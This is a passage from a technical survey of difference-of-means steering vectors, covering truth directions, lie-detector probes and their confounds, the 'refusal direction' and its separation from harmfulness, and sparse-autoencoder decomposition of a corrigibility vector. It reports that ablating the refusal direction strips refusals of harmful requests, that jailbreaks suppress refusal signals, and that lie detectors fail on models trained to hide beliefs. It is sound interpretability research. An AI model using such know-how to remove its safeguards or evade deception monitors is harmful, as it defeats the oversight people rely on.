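The directions in the last row came from text that makes no factual claims and ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. The mean difference between these two groups still moved false statements 70 per cent of the way to TRUE. In the Spanish translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to the statement, so pushing a statement towards "likely" may have much the same effect as pushing it towards "true". The test shows that the mean difference contains something the model uses to label these statements, but it doesn't establish that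 the model is using truth.

### Why a probe points elsewhere

Given the same activations, why would the two methods find different directions? Suppose that the activations of true and false statements have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with different means, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, and the same covariance matrix $S$, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. The log density of an activation $a$ in a class with mean $\mu$ is, up to a constant,

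$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(a-\mu)$$

The best classifier compares the two densities. When one subtracts the log density for false from the log density for true, the term $a^\top S^{-1}a$ cancels, because both classes share it. With $v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, what remains is

$$\log\frac{p(a \mid \text{true})}{p(a \mid \text{false})} = v^\top S^{-1} a + \text{constant}$$

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $a$, with weights $w = S^{-1}v$. Marks and Tegmark prove that, under these assumptions and with unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction. The probe's direction is therefore the mean difference, corrected for how activations vary within each class.

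Two coordinates are enough to see what the correction does. Let the classes differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so $v = (1, 0)$. Both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, and their correlation is 0.8. Then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}v = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The probe points along $(1, -0.8)$, giving a large weight to the second coordinate, whose mean is the same for true and false statements. The second coordinate is useful because it predicts most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first leaves the gap between the class means at 1 but cuts the standard deviation of the score from 1 to 0.6. With equal numbers of true and false statements, accuracy rises from 69 to 80 per cent.

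The direction $(1, -0.8)$ is a stranger choice for a steering vector, because it lowers the second coordinate and true statements show no such shift.

It is also shorter. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by its own classifier's score, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For the mean difference this gives $v$ itself. For a probe with weights $w$ it gives

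$$\theta = \frac{w \cdot v}{\|w\|^2}\, w, \qquad \|\theta\| = \|v\|\cos(v, w)$$

which is never longer than $v$. In the example, $\theta$ is $(0.61, -0.49)$, with a length of 0.78. Some of the mean difference's lead in the causal test may therefore come from a bigger push. It probably isn't the whole story, because in the tool-use experiment the mean difference beat the probe at equal length.

### Weights and patterns

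Neuroscientists had this problem with classifiers of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of one electrode that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$. Anyone who assumed that large weights show where the brain signal is would wrongly conclude that it is equally present at both electrodes.

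Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights, which describe how to combine measurements to recover a signal, from the signal's pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. Someone building a brain-computer interface needs good weights, but a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs the pattern. For a single linear classifier, their conversion from one to the other is

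$$\text{pattern} = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data $x$. If $w$ is the best classifier $S^{-1}v$, this gives a multiple of $v$, so the pattern is the mean difference. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used the conversion to find out which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder.

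The mean difference $v$ describes how activations differ between true and false statements, while the probe's weights describe how best to tell them apart. Both can include confounds. If the true statements in the dataset are also more likely than the false ones, $v$ includes that difference in likelihood, and multiplying by $S^{-1}$ doesn't remove it. A probe will even put extra weight on a confound with little noise.

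### What Belrose proved about steering

The effect of steering depends on how the later layers use the activation, which a researcher usually doesn't know. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a research group, proved that the mean difference is in one sense the safest steering direction in this situation. The theorem assumes that the model computes some concept as a linear score $\beta \cdot a + \alpha$, with unknown $\beta$. This concept can differ from the one in the labels, as long as the score predicts the labels better than the best constant guess would. The theorem also requires a convex loss that never rises when the score moves towards the correct label, which covers the losses in common use.

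Under these assumptions, $\beta \cdot v$ is always positive. If it were zero or negative, the average score of true statements would be no higher than that of false ones, and by convexity the score could not do better than a constant. Adding the mean difference therefore raises every score that satisfies the assumptions.

No other direction has this guarantee, because for any direction not parallel to $v$, some permissible $\beta$ makes the result arbitrarily bad. In the example above, a model might use $\beta = (1, 2)$. Adding $v = (1, 0)$ then raises the score by 1, but adding the probe direction $(1, -0.8)$ lowers it by 0.6 ($1 - 1.6 = -0.6$).

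The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. If a researcher knew $\beta$, pushing along it would have the largest effect of any push of the same length. Real models also have many nonlinear layers after the intervention, so a mean difference can steer badly without contradicting the theorem, as in the earlier case with conflicting instructions.

The theorem also makes successful steering weaker evidence that a direction represents truth. Adding the mean difference between true and false statements raises any linear score that helps to predict the labels, including a score for likelihood or common belief. The direction should therefore steer fairly well even if the model never computes whether a statement is true.

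### Statements with "not"

Negation is a simple test of whether a truth direction depends on context, because inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth but leaves nearly all of its words in place. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements that almost never contained a negation. Accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37 to 41 per cent on negations of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), clearly worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent. The probes were small neural networks, so the weakness is not limited to linear methods.

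A probe that merely failed to generalise to negated statements would score around 50 per cent on them. These probes scored below that, so they must have learned something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions. Write $\tau$ for truth (+1 for true, −1 for false) and $p$ for polarity (+1 for affirmative, −1 for negated). For a statement from topic $i$, with mean $\mu_i$,

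$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

The general direction $t_G$ follows truth whatever the polarity, and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ changes sign with "not". The difference between true and false is then $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the two differences is

$$\frac{\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2}{\|t_G\|^2 + \|t_P\|^2}$$

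This is −0.6 if $t_P$ is twice as long as $t_G$, zero if they are equally long, and 0.6 if $t_G$ is twice as long. In the first case, a direction made only from affirmative statements classifies negated statements backwards. In Llama 2 13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, then perpendicular to it, and finally roughly the same.

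The sign of $\tau p$ makes it easier to see what $t_P$ encodes. It is +1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. Replacing France with Spain makes it −1 for both statements. So $\tau p$ indicates whether the two names belong together, a property Marks and Tegmark had suggested and called "close association". Likelihood behaves similarly. In Llama 2 70B, truth correlates with log probability at 0.85 for the city statements and at −0.63 for their negations, presumably because "France" is a likely continuation whether or not the sentence contains "not".

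Balancing the data helps here, as it did with the answer letters. The average of $2(t_G + t_P)$ and $2(t_G - t_P)$ is $2t_G$, so a mean difference over equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the association part, $t_P$, as long as the model fits this equation. Bürger and colleagues trained their detector on both kinds of statement. In scenarios that led a model to lie, the detector recognised lies with 95 per cent accuracy, against 79 per cent for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues can't rule out that $t_G$ is a mixture of several features that happened to agree in all their tests.

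### Searching without labels

Labels limit this research to statements whose truth people already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. The researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trains the probe to assign each version a probability of being true. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would satisfy both requirements.

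Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy both requirements. Such a property $h$ is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. A probe that gives the "Yes" version probability $h$ and the "No" version $1 - h$ meets both requirements perfectly, even if $h$ is whether the question mentions a banana.

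They then ran a similar test on film reviews with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes had been good at telling whether a review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead. Two simpler methods without labels, clustering and taking the direction of greatest variation, did the same. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the content of the review.

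The banana result is odd because both versions of a prompt ended in the same word, so pairing should have cancelled the word's effect. The word must have changed how the model represented the difference between the two answers, and a plain sum of features leaves out this kind of interaction. The Alice result has a similar complication. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might track Alice's opinion, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer.

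A mean difference computed with correct labels is much less prone to this failure, because "Banana" appears equally often with both labels. But if Alice were right 80 per cent of the time, agreement with her would be a confound.

### Likelihood, compliance and the speaker

Levinstein and Herrmann also raised an objection that balancing for "not" doesn't address. Researchers can label only uncontroversial statements, and among these, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online, found in textbooks, or acceptable to say. More data of the same kind can't separate truth from these properties. Separating them requires data in which some statements are true but lack the other property, or have it but are false, and most such data has appeared recently.

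von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception. They first had models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected both the characters' false answers and the truthful answers of the ordinary assistant. They then put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. Three further tests set truth against one other property each:

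- *Likelihood*: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more probable continuation.
- *The character's belief*: the prompt describes someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13.
- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. Each is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

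| Probe | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| City and translation statements, with negations | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Large set of honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answer to a follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
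| One pair: "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first two rows, probes with balanced negations rank true answers higher even when the model assigns them lower probability, which largely rules out likelihood as the explanation for their scores. But these probes fail badly on compliance, as do nearly all the published probes. The only exception came from a single pair of answers to "Are you being deceptive?", and it scored 0.000 on the character's belief. Most of the probes were logistic regressions, so training a classifier did not protect against a confound in the data.

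The researchers trained the new probe on the same kinds of statement, plus questions for which the prompt requires a wrong answer, so its perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the character answers is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Still, the list of confounds is probably incomplete, because in Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 on the characters.

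Whether a direction follows truth or the speaker also depends on how the model came to say false things. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make arithmetic mistakes only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and simple probes could still recover the right answer. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. Activation-based detectors worked on models that were only prompted to lie, and did better on more capable ones, but their performance dropped sharply on these 13.

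Training can also change which statements score as true along a direction. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger's general truth direction, $t_G$, once on the original Qwen3-32B, using four sets of 354 statements, then applied it to versions fine-tuned for the study on differing accounts of the world. If the direction follows what a version accepts, negating a claim from its own account should lower the score, and negating a claim from a rival account should raise it. The scores changed as predicted in all 12 testable cases. A direction that only responded to familiar subject matter would not produce this pattern, so the result suggests that $t_G$ tracks what a model has learned to treat as true, whether or not it is true.

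Another possibility is that truth directions encode confidence, but the evidence is divided. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in conversations with Qwen 2.5 7B, a fixed truth probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept, which looks more like commitment to an answer than truth. The same paper cites work by Miao and Ungar in which a probe for accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind the confidence a model states in words.

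*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with the confidence implied by a model's output probabilities. The probes were far better at separating right from wrong answers to questions about popular misconceptions, so they can't have been measuring output confidence alone. On ordinary questions, the two methods did about equally well. Within one dataset, classifying answers by their distances to the mean of the right answers and the mean of the wrong ones worked about as well as a trained probe, provided that the researchers first reduced the activations to a few informative dimensions.

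Neither method found a direction that worked on every dataset. A probe that Cho and colleagues trained on the misconceptions scored near chance on three other datasets and below chance on a fourth, HaluEval. A new probe trained on HaluEval was almost perfect on it, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the first probe's. Training on several datasets together restored much of the transfer in instruction-tuned models, as adding negated statements had done on a smaller scale.

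Even a direction that passes all these tests might encode something slightly different from truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. This matches actual truth for the capital of France but not for a widely repeated mistake, which researchers can only include in a test if they know it is a mistake.

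## The refusal direction: harmfulness, refusal and the number of dimensions

Refused requests, like true statements, share properties besides the one being studied. Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests, so comparing refused requests with answered ones also means comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The refusal direction, the best-known difference-of-means direction, comes from this comparison.

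In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful instructions from collections used in safety research and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they recorded activations on the tokens that the chat format adds between the instruction and the reply, when the model has read the request but hasn't yet answered. They then subtracted the mean activation for the harmless instructions from the mean for the harmful ones.

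The claim that a single direction mediates refusal rests on two results. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful ones, with little change on most tests of general ability. The evidence for the multiple-choice refusal vector was much weaker, because that vector barely affected open answers.

But the two sets of instructions differ in at least five ways:

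- *topic*, such as violence or defamation against household and health questions
- *tone*, since harmful requests tend to be about unpleasant things
- *the judgement* that the request is harmful
- *the decision* to refuse it
- *the first words of the reply*, such as "I'm sorry" against "Sure"

All five can contribute to the vector, and the steered replies don't show which of them matters. With the vector added, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The vector may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may only have started a refusal, which the model then completed with a typical reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector could represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

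### Judging harm and refusing

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and looked at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt.

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. The neighbouring positions they checked did not show this grouping. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A mean difference from one position may therefore contain mostly harmfulness and a mean difference from the other mostly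 refusal, even though the two positions can be just a few tokens apart. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate can't tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. If a vector contains a judgement of harm, adding it should move the answer towards "Certainly". If it contains a tendency to refuse, it should move the answer towards "No". These were the typical results:

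| Request in question | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (vector added) | No (vector added) |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (vector reversed) | No (vector added) |

The most informative result is in the bottom right cell, where the model, with the refusal direction added, denied that making a bomb could cause harm. One would expect a vector for harm or danger to have the opposite effect. A commenter on LessWrong objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues suggested in reply that the direction mainly brings out words that express refusal in the given context, which may be shallower than a general concept of declining.

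The harmfulness signal also seems more stable than the refusal signal. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on it, and some jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety training) lowered the refusal signal while the activations still grouped with those for harmful requests. A detector based on this grouping recognised 75 per cent of persuasion-based jailbreaks in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both.

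The harmfulness direction has its own confounds because it is still the mean activation over harmful requests minus the mean over harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues found that it varied more between risk categories than the refusal direction did. This may be because models represent different harms differently, or because the vectors also encode the topics of the requests.

### The first words of a refusal

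A vector that changed only the first words of a reply could still produce many complete refusals. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied this with a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. Of 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer 147 and got 402 wrong. Kazei compared the difference-of-means direction between refusals and wrong answers with a trained probe.

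The two directions were 63 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.45). The mean difference also included the topic and date of the questions. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, compared with 246 of the 402 wrong answers (61 per cent), so "after the cutoff" enters the vector with a weight of 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. The probe direction mostly reflected the words the model was about to write, since nearly all of the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff".

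On 30 questions that the model had originally got wrong, pushing the activations along the probe direction made nearly every reply open like a refusal, but only 30 per cent were refusals and the rest went on to give an answer. When Kazei instead forced the reply to start with "As", without changing the activations, 37 per cent were refusals. With so few questions, this difference means little, and the direction seems to have done no more than set the first word. Kazei didn't test whether this direction matches the one for harmful requests, so the result is a reason for caution about refusal vectors in general but doesn't show what Arditi's contains.

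### Different vectors with the same effect

Different sets of refused requests can give quite different vectors, though one might expect them to be roughly the same if a single direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, made vectors for 11 categories of request. Some categories were about safety, such as hate speech and crime. Others covered requests that were incomplete, that the model had no means of carrying out, or that treated the model as a person. Most pairs of vectors had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

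These cosines are hard to interpret because nearly all of the vectors used the same benign prompts as their contrast set. If the mean activations for two categories and for the benign prompts are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The vectors from the benign mean to the two category means then meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5, even though the two categories are no more similar to each other than either is to the benign prompts. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal component.

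Steering gives better evidence of a single dimension. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered models refused half of the harmful and half of the benign prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with any of the 11 vectors raised both rates to at least 92 per cent. The results were similar in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, except for the vector from incomplete requests. That vector raised the rates to only 65 and 70 per cent in Llama and left them roughly unchanged in Qwen, at 50 and 47 per cent.

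When nearly every prompt gets a refusal, the refusal rate can't measure differences in how well the vectors work. At lower strengths, the vectors from categories unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually but followed the same overall pattern.

The vectors differed more in the wording they produced. The one from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model isn't human, the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety vectors produced mentions of illegality or harm. So each vector probably contains a shared component that causes refusal and a specific one that affects the stated reason. Sparse autoencoder features also suggested a shared core with additions for each category.

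*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched directly for directions that control refusal, without averaging over requests. It looked for whole cones of them. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the cone is the set of all combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

and the aim was that every direction in the set should control refusal. The researchers sampled 256 vectors from each cone to check this, and found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Kazei's refusals of unknown facts show something similar on a smaller scale. Three directions that were 50 to 81 degrees apart all produced the same refusal openings.

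### Why one direction can be enough

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for refusal, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. A direction can pass both tests without being the only one that does, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model refuses whenever $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of two features whose directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are perpendicular unit vectors. Harmful requests have 1 unit of each feature and harmless requests have none, so the mean difference is $f_1 + f_2$.

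Adding 2 units along $f_1$ alone makes the model refuse a harmless request. Removing $f_1$ from a harmful request leaves a total of 1, which is below the threshold, so the model no longer refuses. $f_1$ is therefore sufficient and necessary for refusal, and by symmetry so is $f_2$. The same is true of every direction between them, which can be written as $d = a f_1 + b f_2$, where $a$ and $b$ are not negative and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. Adding 2 units along $d$ gives a total of $2(a+b)$, which is at least 2, and removing $d$ from a harmful request leaves $2 - (a+b)^2$, which is at most 1.

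One direction is enough to control this model's refusals, but any direction in a two-dimensional cone would work equally well, and the behaviour depends on two features. The cone result is compatible with Arditi's finding that one direction is enough, and contradicts only the claim that the refusal direction is unique.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured the first of these numbers in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They require that adding a direction produces the behaviour and that removing it suppresses the behaviour, with coherent text in both cases. They then extend this requirement from single directions to subspaces, which contain all combinations of several directions. A behaviour has steering dimensionality $t$ if control improves as the subspace grows to $t$ dimensions and hardly improves after that.

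They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the subspaces from 200 contrasting examples using three methods, one of which gives the ordinary mean difference in one dimension. For refusals of harmful requests, a single direction was enough in both models, and further dimensions added little. All three methods worked in Qwen and two worked in Llama, so here too different directions gave similar control.

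Wang and colleagues also studied what they call refusal in general contexts, such as when a model has been told to refuse everything and someone asks about nuclear fission. To find vectors for this kind of refusal, they contrasted refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions. Removing even a five-dimensional subspace had little effect on refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it changed them but also made the text less coherent. Removing the subspace found from harmful requests hardly suppressed this kind of refusal either.

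The original vector therefore doesn't seem to contain a general concept of declining that all refusals depend on. Similarly, when Joad and colleagues removed their safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

It is less clear that general refusal has more than five dimensions. Wang and colleagues took the activations for harmful requests from prompts without a reply, but those for general refusal from the end of a finished reply. A model that has just refused may represent refusal differently from one that is about to refuse. If so, the five dimensions could have failed because they came from the wrong position, regardless of how many dimensions general refusal has.

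### Refusal and emotion

Emotional tone was one of the five differences between harmful and harmless requests, and a vector for emotional tone affects refusal even when it isn't computed from those requests. *Representation Engineering* (2023) reported that increasing "happiness" inside Llama 2 Chat made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Braun gives this link between positive sentiment and refusal as an example of entanglement.

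However, arousal may describe what changed better than positive sentiment does. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made difference-of-means vectors for 27 emotions, with neutral texts as the contrast set. They derived one axis for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and one for arousal (calm to activated) from these vectors. Arousal consistently affected refusal. Lowering it in Llama 3.1 8B raised the refusal rate from 20 to 86 per cent on one benchmark and from 8 to 86 per cent on another, and raising it made refusals less common. Random directions had no systematic effect.

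In a separate test on neutral prompts, steering towards pleasant emotions raised the arousal of the text by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and steering along the arousal axis raised it by 0.50. The earlier happiness result could therefore be partly or mostly an effect of arousal.

Sun and colleagues suggest that steering along the valence and arousal axes affects refusal by changing how likely the model is to use particular words. "Sorry" and "can't" lie in a different part of the valence–arousal plane from "sure" and "here". If this explanation is right, the entanglement is at least partly between emotion and the vocabulary of refusal, and is little evidence of how the model judges harm.

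Emotion in the prompt can have a different effect from emotion added by steering. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a first-person emotional statement before otherwise unchanged requests. For benign requests, this moved the activations towards refusal along a probe direction, and the refusal rate in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.2 to 21.4 per cent. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift. Emotional statements presumably raise arousal, but raising arousal made refusals rarer in the steering experiments. The relation between emotion and refusal therefore depends on context, and a single cosine between two vectors can't fully describe it.

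## A corrigibility vector and the AxBench benchmark: comparison with sparse autoencoder features

In the refusal studies, researchers found topic, tone and wording in their vectors by suspecting each confound and then testing for it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to offer a quicker way. An SAE has thousands of directions, many already labeled, so a researcher might pass a difference-of-means vector through it to see which of those directions make up the vector.

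An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a code $z$, a long list that gives the amount of each feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z(a) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. Many of the studies below use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, in which $\sigma$ also removes any value below a threshold learned for each feature. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions $d_i$, so the rebuilt activation is $b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$ with every $z_i \ge 0$. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the number of features in use:

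$$L = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in the code. The resulting dictionary has tens of thousands of features, few of which are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder weights detect a feature, while the feature's decoder direction describes what it adds to the activation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) compare this to the distinction between weights and patterns in brain data, so they treat the decoder direction as the feature's representation.

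The decoder's sum looks almost the same as the sum of features used earlier to derive the contents of a difference-of-means vector. This resemblance alone does not justify computing $z(v)$ for a steering vector $v$ and treating the code as the vector's list of feature weights.

### The code of a vector of zeros

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) used sparse autoencoders to decompose a corrigibility vector. They made the vector in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B at layer 14, where steering worked best, from 340 multiple-choice pairs with randomised letters. Earlier attempts by other researchers to decompose steering vectors had given mixed results. In GPT-2 XL, for example, some features looked relevant and others didn't, and removing the seemingly irrelevant ones sometimes improved steering.

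As a check, they also gave the SAE a vector of zeros. It contains nothing, so its code ought to be empty. The table covers the five most active features for each input, with a dash where a feature was not in that input's top five:

| SAE feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the zero vector |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | – |
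| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | – | 11.84 |

Four of the five features are the same. For a zero input, the encoder computes only $\sigma(b_{\text{enc}})$, so the activations on the right come entirely from the encoder's bias. Reporting feature 4888 as the main component of corrigibility would therefore mean interpreting this constant bias.

The corrigibility vector's contribution to a feature is the difference between the feature's activation on that vector and its activation on the zero vector. This is only 6.0 for feature 4888 and 0.4 for feature 15603. Feature 12695 ranks third, but the corrigibility vector raised it more, by at least 11.9, because it isn't among the zero vector's top five features and so its activation there was at most 10.74.

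The bias has so much influence partly because the vector is far shorter than an ordinary activation, but lengthening the vector doesn't remove that influence. For instance, the offset shared by all ordinary activations is strongly negative along feature 4888, and the SAE has learned a positive bias to compensate, so the feature's activation on random text is around zero. A difference of means lacks this offset, so nothing cancels the bias. If the corrigibility vector were ten times as long, its contribution to feature 4888 would grow from 6 to 60, and the activation would rise from 95 to about 149.

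### Negative weights

The encoder's bias can be worked around, but the sign of the weights is a more basic problem. A feature that is more active on the contrast set has a negative weight in a difference of means, but an SAE code can't contain negative numbers. Mayne and colleagues found that, of the features active on either the corrigible or the non-corrigible answers, 51.2 per cent were more active on the non-corrigible ones. The SAE's code for the vector gave these features a value of zero.

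That figure is not very surprising, because we would expect each of two answers to the same question to activate about half of the features more strongly than the other does. The count treats tiny differences like large ones, so it doesn't establish that half of the vector's effect comes from negative weights. But it does mean that about half of the candidate features can't appear in the code at all.

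Negative weights can also create ingredients that aren't there. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible answers and inactive on the corrigible ones, so its weight in the vector is negative. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either. However, the two directions have a cosine of −0.82, so they point in nearly opposite ways. If the vector contains −1 unit of feature 14004, its projection on feature 3517 is

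$$(-1) \times (-0.82) = +0.82$$

The SAE therefore wrongly included feature 3517 in its decomposition. This error doesn't occur with ordinary activations, because they can contain feature 14004 only in positive amounts. Positive amounts push the value for feature 3517 below zero, and $\sigma$ then sets it to zero.

Some researchers keep the SAE's dictionary but replace its encoder with a search for the coefficients that best reconstruct the vector. This avoids the bias, but pairs such as features 14004 and 3517 remain ambiguous. Less of one is nearly the same direction as more of the other, so the vector alone isn't enough to determine which description is right.

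### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

The activations behind the vector can settle it. Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding every activation separately and subtracting the average codes:

$$w = \overline{z(a^+)} - \overline{z(a^-)}$$

The SAE now processes only ordinary activations, and the weights in $w$ can be negative. Feature 14004 gets a negative weight and feature 3517 gets a weight near zero, which matches how active they were on the answers.

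This repair has a cost. Write $e = a - \hat{a}$ for the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Decoding $w$ then gives the original vector except for the difference in average error:

$$v = W_{\text{dec}}\, w + \left(\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-}\right)$$

Errors that are the same on both sides of a pair cancel, but systematic differences between the two sides' errors remain. Because $v$ is short compared with an activation, an error that is small relative to the activation could be large relative to $v$. Mayne and colleagues noted that using two encodings per pair gives SAE errors more influence, and they left testing the method to future work.

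*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) has since used the idea for steering. It makes a vector for a language by averaging the codes of texts in that language and subtracting the average code for all other languages. It reports that these vectors separate languages better and are easier to control than mean differences in the residual stream.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, encode both sets and then look for the features that best tell them apart. They score each feature by the difference between its two average activations, divided by the sum of its variances within the sets. They multiply the $k$ best features by a factor $m$, decode, add the SAE's error back, and only then take the difference of means. Writing $K$ for the chosen features, the result works out as

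$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in K} w_j\, d_j$$

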